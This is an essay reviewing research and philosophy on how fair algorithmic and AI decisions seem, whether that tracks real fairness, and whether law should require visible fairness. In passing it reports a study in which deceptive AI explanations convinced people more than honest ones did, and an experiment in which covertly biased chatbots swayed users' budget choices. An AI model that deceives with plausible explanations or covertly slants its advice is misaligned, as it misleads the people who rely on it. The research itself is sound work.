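Companies and regulators often propose notices and impact statements to make automated decisions more acceptable. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, tested such measures in nine surveys about decisions by private firms. They varied the importance of the decision, its outcome, the safeguards around it and the information the algorithm used, then asked people how legitimate the decision was. Varying these features together let them compare how much each one mattered.

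Decisions seemed more legitimate when the outcome was good, and the chance to appeal helped when it was bad. Notices and impact statements generally made no difference to how legitimate a decision seemed. People objected most to algorithms that used arbitrary or morally dubious information, such as a person's race or the day of the week, and neither a good outcome nor the chance to appeal could make up for that.

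These participants knew what information the algorithm used because the story included it. The refused claimant in the invented case does not, and can only wonder whether the model counted her surname. The surveys therefore suggest that an opaque system hides one of the things people care about most, and a notice that merely says an algorithm made the decision does not reveal it. The surveys also concerned companies, which people can sometimes avoid, so the figures for a tribunal or benefits agency could well be different.

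### Why the experiments disagree

Results from earlier studies also conflict. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach list several in which people preferred the algorithm. German students rated an algorithm's university admissions decisions as fairer than a committee's. In a Dutch-led study, people thought algorithms fairer than humans when the consequences were severe. Another researcher found no difference between bail decisions made by judges with and without help from a computer program. Most of these experiments took place before 2021, when fewer people had used a conversational AI system, but the reasons their results differ probably still apply.

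Whether people prefer an algorithm or a human depends partly on the task. In a 2021 study, public employees preferred algorithms for simple tasks that were easy to quantify and humans for more complex ones. People may reasonably expect a machine to be better than an official at calculating a fee but worse at judging a person's character.

High stakes are easy to confuse with complexity, because serious decisions also tend to call for more judgement. Martin and Waldman found that algorithmic decisions seemed less legitimate as they became more important. Chen's team found that the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI decisions was not significantly larger for a manslaughter sentence than for a camera refund, although the sentence involved higher stakes as well as moral judgement. To separate the effects of stakes and complexity, researchers would need to keep the task the same and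 change only the stakes, for example by comparing a €50 fine with a €5,000 one under the same rule.

People's opinions of the human decision-maker also matter. In a US experiment on traffic enforcement, black participants preferred a red-light camera to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that their local force had too few black officers. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study, participants rated human decisions as less fair in policing than in the other settings. People who distrust officials may see replacing them with software as an improvement.

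Learning about unfairness can have a similar effect. In a 2024 experiment that Sargeant describes, information about unequal sentencing made ordinary Germans more willing to accept AI in sentencing. It did not change the views of Bavarian judges, who already knew about the inequality and started out more sceptical of AI. In the US survey of 1,800 people, black participants gave somewhat higher ratings for legitimacy and procedural justice than white and Hispanic participants. The researchers suggest that some groups may see AI as a corrective to human bias, but the higher ratings were overall averages, so they are weak evidence of a preference for AI.

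The outcome of a decision could affect how fair people rate it, but some of the studies cannot show this because they did not vary the outcome. John Smith lost in every version of his story, and the Dublin participants all imagined losing. Losers have more reason to look for faults in a procedure, and the use of an unfamiliar machine is an obvious one. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach did not tell people the outcome, which may partly explain why even full automation scored above the midpoint in their study.

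Most of these experiments also measure how people react to being told that a machine was involved. In another study Sargeant describes, conducted in Britain in 2025 with 288 participants, people who did not know the source of some legal advice were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's. When participants knew the source, the difference disappeared. The advice was no worse, so the label seems to have removed the model's advantage. An agency that discloses its use of AI may therefore seem less fair than one that hides it, at least while the use stays hidden.

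Nearly all the evidence comes from short fictional stories, which is its most serious limitation. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants spent about eight minutes on three scenarios and earned $1.50. Someone waiting for a decision on her rent money might care far more than they did about who read the file, or only about getting a correct answer quickly. Sargeant found no UK research on how AI-assisted processes affect the people whose legal cases they handle.

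The little evidence from people who have used such tools suggests that attitudes can shift quickly. In a small American study, 15 people tried an AI tool for legal help, and their average trust in it rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6, even though it gave them invented case citations. They were seeking information rather than receiving a ruling, and 15 people are too few to generalize from. Still, their reaction is a reason not to assume that people who dislike the idea of an AI decision will feel the same way after dealing with one.

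Attitudes may also have changed since the early experiments. Chen's team collected its data in 2020 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the size of the gap it found may not reflect attitudes today. Most participants then had to imagine a computer that could listen to John's arguments and explain its reasoning, but many people have since used one. The 2026 experiment with AI, human and hybrid judges still found a penalty for full automation, but we cannot tell from it whether the penalty has shrunk, because it used a different case and different measures. Repeating the 2021 bail experiment with the original wording would be an inexpensive way to find out.

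## Does seeming fair track being fair?

If people's fairness ratings tracked a system's actual fairness, the benefits agency could survey its claimants instead of auditing its model. Testing this requires a system whose fairness researchers already know, and few studies have one. The evidence suggests that people can respond to unfairness when they see its effects but often miss it when they don't.

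### Fair by which measure?

Researchers who call a model fair usually mean that some statistic is equal across groups, and they disagree about which one. Three common measures are:

- Demographic parity: the model approves the same share of each group.
- Equalized odds: among people who qualify, the model approves the same share of each group, and among people who don't, it wrongly approves the same share of each group.
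- Accuracy parity: the model is right equally often for each group.

Suppose 100 people in each of two groups claim a benefit, and the law entitles 50 people in group A but only 20 in group B. A model that makes no mistakes satisfies equalized odds and accuracy parity but fails demographic parity, because it approves 50 people in one group and 20 in the other. Another model approves 35 people in each group and makes as few mistakes as that allows:

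| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled to the benefit | 50 | 20 |
| Approved | 35 | 35 |
| Entitled but refused | 15 | 0 |
| Not entitled but approved | 0 | 15 |
| Decided correctly | 85 | 85 |

This model satisfies demographic parity and accuracy parity, but it rejects 30% of the eligible people in group A and none in group B. Two people who accept every number in the table could still disagree about whether the model is fair.

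When groups differ in their underlying rates, a single model will typically have different error rates for each group, even if nobody has discriminated. Statisticians call this infra-marginality. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested how people judge such differences. Eighty-five people, most of them familiar with machine learning, rated imaginary cancer-detection systems from 1 (most unfair) to 7 (most fair). In one question, a model trained only on patients of "Race A" was right 88% of the time, and a model trained only on "Race B" was right 78% of the time. Participants then rated three systems trained on both groups. One was 88% accurate for both groups, another was 83% accurate for both, and the third kept the original 88% and 78%.

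Participants preferred equal accuracy when the separate models did equally well or when they had no information about those models. When the separate models differed by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the gap. They rated it clearly above the compromise, but its lead over the system that matched the better group was less certain. Even a tie would be odd, because the system that matched the better group was more accurate for one race and no less accurate for the other. Tong and colleagues suggest that people treated the separate models' results as a baseline and judged departures from it. Some participants may also have doubted that anyone could build the more accurate system.

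Participants' judgments also depended on how much training data each race had. When the race with more data had better results, the three systems' ratings did not differ significantly. When it had worse results, participants more often favoured keeping the gap, apparently because they took it as a sign that cancer was harder to detect in that group. They responded to measured performance, but not in the way parity measures imply. They had also read accuracy figures for each group, which the public seldom sees.

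In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) argue that a fair system must pass both a formal check and a test of how fair it seems to the people it affects. They expect people to judge a system against their own idea of how it works, which may be incomplete or wrong. The project is at an early stage and has no data yet. If both tests are required, a system that passes the formal check could still fail the second because people believe something false about it.

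### What people notice

*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) summarises the most encouraging result, which comes from a simulated hiring exercise. Researchers varied how fairly an algorithm shortlisted candidates, and people rated the fairer versions as fairer and trusted them more.

People are worse at spotting the causes of unfairness. *Racial bias in AI training data* (2025) reports three experiments, with 769 participants in total, on a prototype that recognised emotions in faces. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, some of the training data showed only white faces as happy and only black faces as unhappy. Participants generally didn't notice this and judged the system's bias by its performance instead. Black participants, however, saw more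 bias when all the unhappy faces were black.

A benefits claimant usually can't judge performance either, because she sees only one decision. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 10% of entitled claimants in one group and 5% in another. That is a serious disparity, but nine in ten entitled people in the worse-treated group still get the right decision. Those who don't cannot tell from their refusal letters that the other group is wrongly refused less often.

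A person affected by a decision can see whether it went her way. *AI-Based Decision Making* (Esch, Fares and colleagues, 2026) studied how much this matters in 39 real university courses in Germany, a useful addition to studies based on fictional stories. The 329 students had ranked the topics they wanted, and the same algorithm allocated topics in every course. Some lecturers told their students that an AI had decided. Others claimed to have decided themselves, and took a short break to make this believable. Some lecturers in each group also told students that the process was fair.

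Neither the supposed decision-maker nor the assurance of fairness made a difference to the fairness ratings, which averaged between 3.66 and 3.79 out of 5 in the four groups. But students who were happier with their topics rated the allocation much fairer, even when rating the procedure, which was identical for everyone. The researchers did not control who got a good topic, so a student in a bad mood may have given everything low ratings. The stakes were also low. Still, the ratings would have been a poor guide to how the algorithm worked.

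Audit results may not change this much. Rasel and colleagues describe another experiment that compared five kinds of explanation, including one based on an audit. Whether the outcome was favourable affected perceived fairness more than the kind of explanation did.

### More impartial, but less popular

People can prefer a human decision-maker even when they think an AI would be less biased. In the first of three studies in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022), 118 people imagined applying for jobs at two companies, one where an experienced manager decided and one where an AI did. They rated which would be more impartial on a scale from −10 (the manager) to +10 (the AI). The average was +4.18, yet 76.7% preferred the manager. They also thought the manager was more likely to hire them, and one explained that "the machine doesn't take into account my charm".

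In the second study, 369 people chose whether a biased human or an unbiased AI should make decisions about jobs, layoffs, loans and university places. When the human's bias would help them, 63% chose the human, but only 19% did when it would hurt them. When they did not know which way the bias went, 63% chose the AI. Knowing about the bias therefore reversed people's usual preference for humans, unless they stood to gain from it.

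The third study, which was less explicit, asked 318 people to imagine that others in their profession either respected them or looked down on them. An AI interviewer was the choice of 19.3% of those who imagined being respected and 41.4% of those who imagined being looked down on, so most people in both groups still chose the human. The full reversal may depend on telling people outright that the human is biased and the program is not, which applicants rarely know.

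A claimant who asks for a human official may therefore be hoping for sympathy rather than impartiality. That can be a good reason to ask, but it isn't evidence that the official would be fairer. People's faith in an AI's impartiality also isn't evidence that a particular model is impartial. The participants in the first study knew that the program was sophisticated and used a lot of data, but not whether anyone had tested it for bias.

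### Explanations that explain nothing

Psychologists call an explanation "placebic" if it looks like a reason but contains no information, such as "we refused your claim because it did not meet our conditions for approval". The sentence about applicable regulations in Henning and Langenbach's letters was nearly placebic, and it raised fairness ratings.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews other experiments and reports mixed results. In one, placebic explanations affected trust in a system that recommended healthy choices as much as real explanations did. In another, they made people much more likely to agree with an AI classifier. In a third, they increased trust only if people thought a human had written them. In a fourth, they made human moderators seem less biased but did not do the same for AI moderators. People may be less willing to accept an empty reason from a machine than from a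 person.

Explanations with real content can also raise trust for the wrong reasons. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that trust in a system rose whether the explanation used rules, pictures or ordinary language. Participants in *Trust Me on This* (2026) compared pairs of AI answers and did not always trust the better one more. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people were more accepting of a deliberately inaccurate system if they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it. The chance to challenge a bad system is worth having, so their acceptance isn't irrational, but that chance doesn't make the system more accurate.

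Explanations cannot hide every flaw in a model. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) tested classifiers that were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Explanations did not increase people's reported trust in any of them, and nobody was fooled by the worst one. But unfair systems are rarely that inaccurate. A model that is right 95% of the time for most people and 85% of the time for a minority will look competent to nearly everyone who uses it.

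People can also stage explanations and audits to mislead. The title of *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) describes one such danger.

Explanations sometimes improve people's judgement. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) examined how often people accept wrong answers from an AI. Those who could not solve a problem themselves did much better when they saw the AI's reasoning, in full or in summary, than when they saw only its answer. Those who already knew the solution needed no explanation. But these problems had right answers, and people could check the reasoning. A claimant can't use a letter explaining one refusal to check how the model treats different groups.

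### Does a human reviewer catch unfairness?

In several of the earlier experiments, people were reassured to learn that a human had checked or supplemented the machine's work. That reassurance is justified only if the human corrects the machine rather than just following it.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) gives some grounds for confidence. It scored the gender fairness of recruiters' shortlists, with higher scores meaning fairer. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 on their own, and 0.791 after recruiters reviewed them. Scores were higher still when recruiters then searched by hand, and higher than when they searched without seeing the recommendations. The review therefore made the shortlists more balanced, although this does not show whether recruiters caught mistakes about particular candidates.

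An older experiment is less reassuring, although its participants were advised by an AI rather than reviewing one. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 American Democrats and Republicans played a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. Each discussed the budget with a chatbot that was liberal, conservative or neutral, without being told which. Democrats who had the conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who had the liberal one cut public safety's share by 6.6 points.

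Only 54% of the people who used a biased chatbot recognised the bias, and they seemed to be swayed about as much as the rest. That comparison is weak, because the researchers could not randomly assign who noticed and may have had too few participants to detect a difference. They also used GPT-3.5, which is now well out of date. But if the result holds for officials, warning a reviewer that a model is biased may not be enough to protect claimants.

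Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, is hard to identify when people disagree about the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that showing a reviewer was wrong to accept an unfair result requires knowing what the fair result would have been. It asks whether someone overseeing a hiring system must use the developer's definition of fairness. The choice of definition can decide the outcome, since a reviewer who wanted demographic parity would pass the model in the table above, while one who wanted equalized odds would reject it. Neither reviewer could see the problem by reading one file at a time.

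### Political slant in chatbots

Political questions often have no agreed right answer against which to check a chatbot for slant, so some researchers measure slant by how people perceive it. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions, on subjects such as the death penalty and school vouchers, to 24 models from eight companies. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans then compared the answers head to head without knowing which model had written them, making 180,126 evaluations in all.

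Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. People saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's, which were statistically indistinguishable from neutral on average. Telling a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that Grok was the most left-leaning model when the team repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025. Grok is made by xAI, the company of Elon Musk, a prominent critic of "woke" AI.

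These ratings are good evidence of how the answers come across. Raters could not react to a brand they disliked, and Democrats had no obvious partisan reason to complain of a left-wing slant. The method also compares models with one another, so no one has to define perfect neutrality.

The ratings are weaker evidence of real slant. Hall accepts that contested political questions have no "ground truth". A neutral score means an answer seemed balanced to these Americans, and people in another country or decade might place the centre elsewhere. People can also see slant in a true statement or balance in an evasive one. In February 2024, Google's Gemini would not say whether Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society. Models told to be neutral used more words like "balance" and "complex", so some of the improvement may have been in tone.

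Comparing answers side by side may also reveal things that ordinary users miss. If one answer on the death penalty mentions victims' families and the other does not, the omission is easy to spot. Someone using a single chatbot has no second answer to compare. Many people in Fisher's experiment were in that position and did not recognise that their chatbot was deliberately slanted.

Another approach is to give chatbots the quizzes that place people on a political scale. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* did this with seven chatbots and found that their results generally did not change as politics shifted in Washington, with Grok the one notable exception. A quiz is easy to repeat and needs no panel of raters, but its results depend on where its designers put the centre. Hall also objects that quizzes don't resemble how people use chatbots.

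Perceived bias can change even when the model does not. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief they held but most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control is beneficial. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

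People who read the warnings were more likely to say afterwards that ChatGPT was biased against their side, although everyone had used the same model with the same instructions. Those who saw the strongest version also argued with it more. Their agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.20 points for people who saw no warning. Anyone relying on a survey of perceived slant would have wrongly concluded that ChatGPT had become more biased.

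## Should the law require fairness to be visible?

A law that required AI systems to seem fair to the public would have counted the suspicions in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment against OpenAI, even though its model had not changed. A law on visible fairness could instead be based on what a fair-minded observer would think, or it could require agencies to give reasons and let independent experts test their models. Several arguments for and against visibility hold for one of these requirements but not for another.

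### Bridges, banks and clocks

The case for regulating appearances depends partly on their effects. In *Regulation for the Sake of Appearance*, the legal scholar Adam Samaha (2012) distinguishes three relations between appearance and reality. *When Things Aren't What They Seem* (Sampson, 2012) summarises them with Samaha's examples of a bridge, a bank and a clock.

How safe a bridge looks can differ from how safe it is, because what people think of it has no effect on whether it stands. But if enough depositors believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they will withdraw their money and it will fail. With a clock, appearance and reality are the same, because the time of day rests on convention. If everyone in a town goes by the town hall clock, it is noon there when that clock shows noon.

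The secret benefits model is mostly like the bridge. If it penalizes people for their surnames, public confidence won't stop it. Looking safe is useful only if the bridge is safe, so a regulator should focus on testing the model and publishing the results.

Some AI systems are also a little like banks, in that a false belief about them can become true partly because people hold it. Suppose members of a minority wrongly believe a recruitment model is biased against them and stop applying. The employer then has fewer examples of good candidates from that group to train the next version on, and the model may become worse at recognising them. The employer therefore has a reason to care about appearances even if the model is sound. But if the model really were biased, reassuring people would only bring more of them into a system that harms them.

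Perceived legitimacy depends on appearance by definition, since a court has it when people believe the court is legitimate. Respect may also depend partly on appearance. A refusal letter without reasons can be disrespectful whatever the model behind it did. But most of what people want from a fair decision, such as getting money the law entitles them to, does not depend on anyone's impression of the decision.

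### Exposure and deterrence

People who build and run AI systems make mistakes, and some put their own interests first. They are likely to do both less often if outsiders can find out. If both claims are true, the law should let outsiders inspect their work.

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) develop this argument using the economic idea of a principal-agent problem, which arises when someone who acts on another's behalf has interests of their own. They regard public bodies, and some private ones, as acting for the public. Outsiders cannot tell whether an agency keeps its model secret to stop fraud, which may be a good reason, or to hide that the model refuses valid claims to save money.

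One proposal is to look first at the pattern of a system's errors. Suppose a benefits model makes 1,000 mistakes and 900 of them are wrongful refusals, or most of the wrongful refusals fall on one ethnic group. The law would then presume that the agency must disclose more, and the agency could rebut the presumption by explaining the pattern. Error figures are a convenient place to start because they are of little use to fraudsters. Someone still has to find the errors, perhaps by having independent assessors decide a sample of cases again.

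Private checks can find faults as well as public ones when the organisation running them has a reason to look. Cofone and Strandburg open with Amazon's experimental tool for screening CVs, which Amazon's own testing showed systematically disadvantaged women. Amazon had a reason to look, since a tool that overlooks good candidates is bad for the company. An agency that saves money on every wrongful refusal has less reason. The argument for visible fairness therefore supports independent checks whose results the public can read, but it doesn't require the public to see the model.

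### Obedience on the cheap

Another argument for visibility is that governing by force is expensive and objectionable, and people comply more readily with decisions they consider legitimate. If they can see that decisions are fair, the state will need less coercion. Karl de Fine Licht and Jenny de Fine Licht argue that limited transparency may be enough for this. An agency would justify its decisions without opening up the whole system, and so would avoid the harm that full transparency can do.

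Nagin and Telep's review found only weak evidence that fairer procedures cause obedience. More seriously, an agency can easily make people believe it is fair when it isn't. If it cared only about compliance, it could offer only empty phrases like the one about applicable regulations in Henning and Langenbach's letters. Limited transparency is a sensible proposal if the justifications state the real grounds for decisions and somebody can catch the agency when they don't, but the aim of getting people to obey requires neither condition.

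### A right to reasons

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model for identifying poorly performing teachers. It was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, uses their case to argue that people have a moral right to an explanation, whatever the law provides. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

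1. People have a weighty interest in being able to speak up for themselves in institutions that have power over them and that they can't avoid.
2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest, and explanations are necessary to protect it.
3. Giving explanations does not cost too much.
4. People therefore have a right to them.

She calls the interest "informed self-advocacy". It covers having a say in what the rules are, planning one's life to meet them, and holding officials to account when they get something wrong. A claimant needs to know the rules to do any of these, but she doesn't need the code. To have a say or hold officials to account, she needs to know the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, she needs to know what people in her position generally have to do to qualify.

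Vredenburgh argues that giving people evidence of unfairness is not enough, using the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest mark, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, complained to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that the tests were discriminatory. But most applicants who learned that they had scored "red" would not know what the score was supposed to measure, let alone that they might have grounds for a complaint.

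Vredenburgh acknowledges a dilemma for her third premise. A simple explanation may leave out whatever went wrong, while a detailed one may be useless to anyone but an expert. Tailoring explanations to each person would be very expensive. She would instead require only a general account of the rules and give people free expert help in using it, much like the help caseworkers provide in welfare offices.

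A general account of how a system works can help people correct its mistakes. An Australian government system looked for people who had been overpaid benefits, and estimated their fortnightly income by spreading their annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for six months with no income would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while on benefits. The system sent out many mistaken debt notices. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could recognise and correct such mistakes without learning how the system had processed their own records.

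Some philosophers doubt that people have a right to an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases such a right would be unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way of getting what people want than some alternative. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but think this is too rare to support a right. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want may be impossible to get from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes.

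How rare those cases are depends on the institution. If an agency samples its decisions, audits the results and reopens doubtful cases, explanations may add little. But good overall outcomes do not help the people the system has wronged, and an error rate does not identify them. An explanation gives each person a chance to find out whether she is one of them.

An explanation that people can use must be true and checkable. Cordasco and colleagues argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go, as a publisher does when she looks for the next good novelist. If she may pick only on grounds that a rejected author could verify, she will probably pick worse books. Human and AI decision-makers both face this trade-off. It is less troubling for decisions about welfare benefits, because legislation sets most of the criteria in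 advance. Cordasco and colleagues also accept that detailed explanations can be owed for other reasons, such as legality and fairness.

Vredenburgh accepts that an explanation is little use without an appeals process, and that a simplified account of a complex model can give people an illusion of understanding. She thinks the right to explanation forbids a system that distributes serious harms or entitlements if nobody can tell people how to meet its rules. Where people compete for something, such as a job, she would allow vaguer explanations, provided all the competitors are equally well informed.

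Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe people proper consideration, and that using an opaque system sometimes breaches this duty. If so, an official who acts on a score she cannot interpret may wrong the claimant even if the score is correct and the claimant never asks about it. This is a good reason for officials to understand their tools, but it doesn't by itself give outsiders a right to inspect those tools.

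### Power used in the open

Other citizens besides the claimant have a stake in how the agency decides. According to a long tradition in political philosophy, a state may use power over citizens only in ways that it can justify to them. Citizens can't assess that justification unless they can learn how the state uses its power, so the state must act openly. John Rawls called this idea publicity. In his well-ordered society, the main institutions satisfy principles of justice, and citizens generally know that they do.

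Seth Lazar applies the idea to algorithms. He argues that reasonably competent members of a political community must be able to determine whether those with power over them exercise it legitimately and with proper authority. The powerful must therefore be able to explain the systems they use, and they owe that explanation to the whole community as well as to the people directly affected. How demanding this is depends on how much training a reasonably competent citizen is assumed to have. If the citizen can be a statistician, publishing a technical audit could be enough, but the German judges in the voting machine case would have rejected that standard for elections.

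Publicity requires better reasons than Vredenburgh's right does. An agency might explain that, to encourage punctuality, it refuses anyone who has missed an appointment. On her account of the difference, this would count as an explanation because it gives the rule and some reason for it. A public justification would need reasons that all citizens should find reasonable, and people who miss appointments because they are in hospital might well object.

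Karlan and Kugelberg also reject this basis for a right to explanation. They object that its supporters demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies based on social or natural science. Governments, for example, set vaccination schedules using models that few citizens could follow. But everyone can read the schedule, and epidemiologists outside government can dispute the model. When a benefits model is secret, people can see neither the policy nor the science behind it. The comparison suggests that publicity requires open rules and open evidence of how well they work, even if the technical details are hard to follow.

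### Accuracy without explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. The philosopher Alex London uses such examples to argue that, in medicine, an AI system's accuracy should matter more than whether anyone can explain it. Patients want treatment that works, and trials can show that it works without showing why. If the most accurate system is also the hardest to explain, a rule that favours explainable systems will leave some patients worse off.

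Bail provides a legal parallel. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* (Winter, 2022) describes an algorithm that Jon Kleinberg and others developed using records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They tested it on more than 100,000 cases that were not used in training. In simulations, it could have cut missed court dates and re-arrests by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more crime. It could have reduced racial disparities at the same time. Judges seem to have given the current charge too much weight, so they were too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too harsh on low-risk people facing serious ones.

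If those figures are right, insisting on a human judge who can give reasons harms defendants and crime victims. But the figures come from simulations, and we have them only because researchers could study the algorithm. Some researchers think it may harm society to hold "inscrutable yet more accurate" algorithms to stricter standards than people. *The Psychologist*, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, points out that "yet more accurate" is an important qualifier. London's argument, like theirs, is about whether a system must be explainable, and it doesn't support using one that nobody independent has tested.

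Explanations can also make final results more accurate by helping people correct mistakes. Suppose 100,000 people are entitled to a benefit. An opaque model wrongly refuses 2,000 of them, and because its letters explain nothing, only one in ten gets the decision reversed, which leaves 1,800 without the benefit. A simpler model wrongly refuses 3,000, but its letters give reasons and half succeed on appeal, which leaves 1,500.

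| | Opaque model | Explained model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused at first | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Put right on appeal | 200 | 1,500 |
| Still without the benefit | 1,800 | 1,500 |

The less accurate model wrongly refuses 1,000 more people but leaves fewer without their money after appeals. This advantage disappears if fewer than 40% succeed on appeal. In medicine, an appeal may not be possible because a patient can rarely change a scan's result by disputing it, so London's case is stronger there than in a benefits office.

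Winter adds that an algorithm can make policy clearer even if its own workings are obscure. Once officials can see how many fewer people they could jail at each level of crime, they have to choose openly between the options. The public never sees that choice when each judge applies a private view of risk.

### The double standard

People often demand more transparency from a machine than from an official. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that this extra demand rests on too high an opinion of people. Humans decide on hunches and then give reasons that may not match what moved them. We don't ask how a hiring committee's brains produced its decision. We accept a reason such as "Candidate B lacks the relevant work experience", an example from *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022). Zerilli and colleagues think AI should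 have to give reasons of that kind and no more. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", which means explaining behaviour through beliefs, aims and reasons instead of through mechanisms.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning in three steps:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
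2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.
3. It is therefore a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.

The first premise fails for some models. An image classifier may rely on a mathematical combination of hundreds of pixels that ordinary language can't describe. Any reason given for its output will be an approximation, and people may be unable to tell how close it is.

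A crash illustrates what is wrong with the second. In 2018 a Boeing 737 Max operating as Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, killing 189 people. Its automatic stability system relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor failed, the system pushed the aircraft's nose down. Someone taking the intentional stance could say that the system "believed" the nose was too high. That explanation would not help an engineer, who needs to know that one faulty sensor could bring down the aircraft. Unlike a judge, software can be redesigned to remove such a flaw, and it has no private life for an inspection to invade.

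Hill gives a different argument against the second premise. He argues that people's hidden mental processes are fairly uniform and familiar, whereas those of AI systems vary widely and change fast. A prejudiced official tends to discriminate in ways that others have seen before, but a model may discriminate in a new way and hide it better. Hill also considers an AI that destroys humanity while following its instructions, which has little relevance to benefit claims. His point about discrimination is more relevant, though it depends on how often models discriminate in new ways.

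Other writers think that software can be the more transparent of the two. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, observe that human decisions are so ambiguous that courts often can't tell whether anyone discriminated. An algorithm could make this far easier to establish, but only if the law imposes suitable requirements, which might include keeping the training data and letting investigators run tests. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) also argues that algorithms are easier than judges to assess for bias, and more consistent, because two identical cases get the same score. (This holds for a fixed scoring formula, but a chatbot can answer the same question differently on two occasions.)

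The law can justify treating people and machines differently by holding both to one principle, that each decision-maker must provide the best evidence of fairness reasonably available. For a judge, that evidence is her reasons and an absence of suspicious ties, while for a model it includes the results of tests that nobody can run on a judge. A judge has some reason to object, because she may have to step down over an appearance of bias that a test could have dispelled if she were software. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* argues that opacity threatens the autonomy of the people affected whether a human or a machine decides, so requiring explanations for them need not favour either.

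### What disclosure costs

Agencies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, including preventing fraud and protecting trade secrets and privacy. The law should not require disclosure that does more harm than good.

Cofone and Strandburg accept that such harm is possible but think that agencies and companies exaggerate it. They define gaming as behaviour that gets people good outcomes they don't deserve, and much of what people do with information about a model doesn't fit that definition. A fraudster who learns that the model flags claims above £500 and asks for £499 is gaming it, but a claimant who learns that she needs a doctor's letter and gets one has improved her claim. Cofone and Strandburg also cite research that found that making a model transparent can improve its predictions even when some people game it.

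They also object to treating disclosure as all or nothing. Applicants, the general public and commercial rivals want different information and can do different kinds of damage with it. The benefits agency could tell claimants which legal conditions they failed, publish its error rates, and show its fraud indicators only to a regulator under a duty of confidence. The £500 threshold would stay secret, but a claimant could still contest her refusal and the public could learn whether refusals fell unfairly on one group.

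Under such an arrangement, someone has to trust the regulator about the part that stays hidden. The arrangement also does not settle how much secrecy is justified. Cofone and Strandburg's most useful suggestion is that an agency that benefits from secrecy should not judge whether it is necessary.

### Prejudice and show

A law that requires AI systems to look fair can also backfire. If it rewards the appearance of fairness, the systems' owners will spend money on appearance. If it makes public belief the test, people with unfounded or bigoted suspicions can block a system that treats everyone properly.

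Samaha's critics raised a version of this worry. He had applied his three relations to campaign finance, where looking corrupt may be a problem even for a government that isn't, and to "broken windows" policing, in which police crack down on minor disorder to try to prevent serious crime. The *Harvard Law Review* published two responses. *The Varieties of Corruption and the Problem of Appearance* (Bauer, 2012) addressed corruption, and Sampson, a sociologist, wrote about policing.

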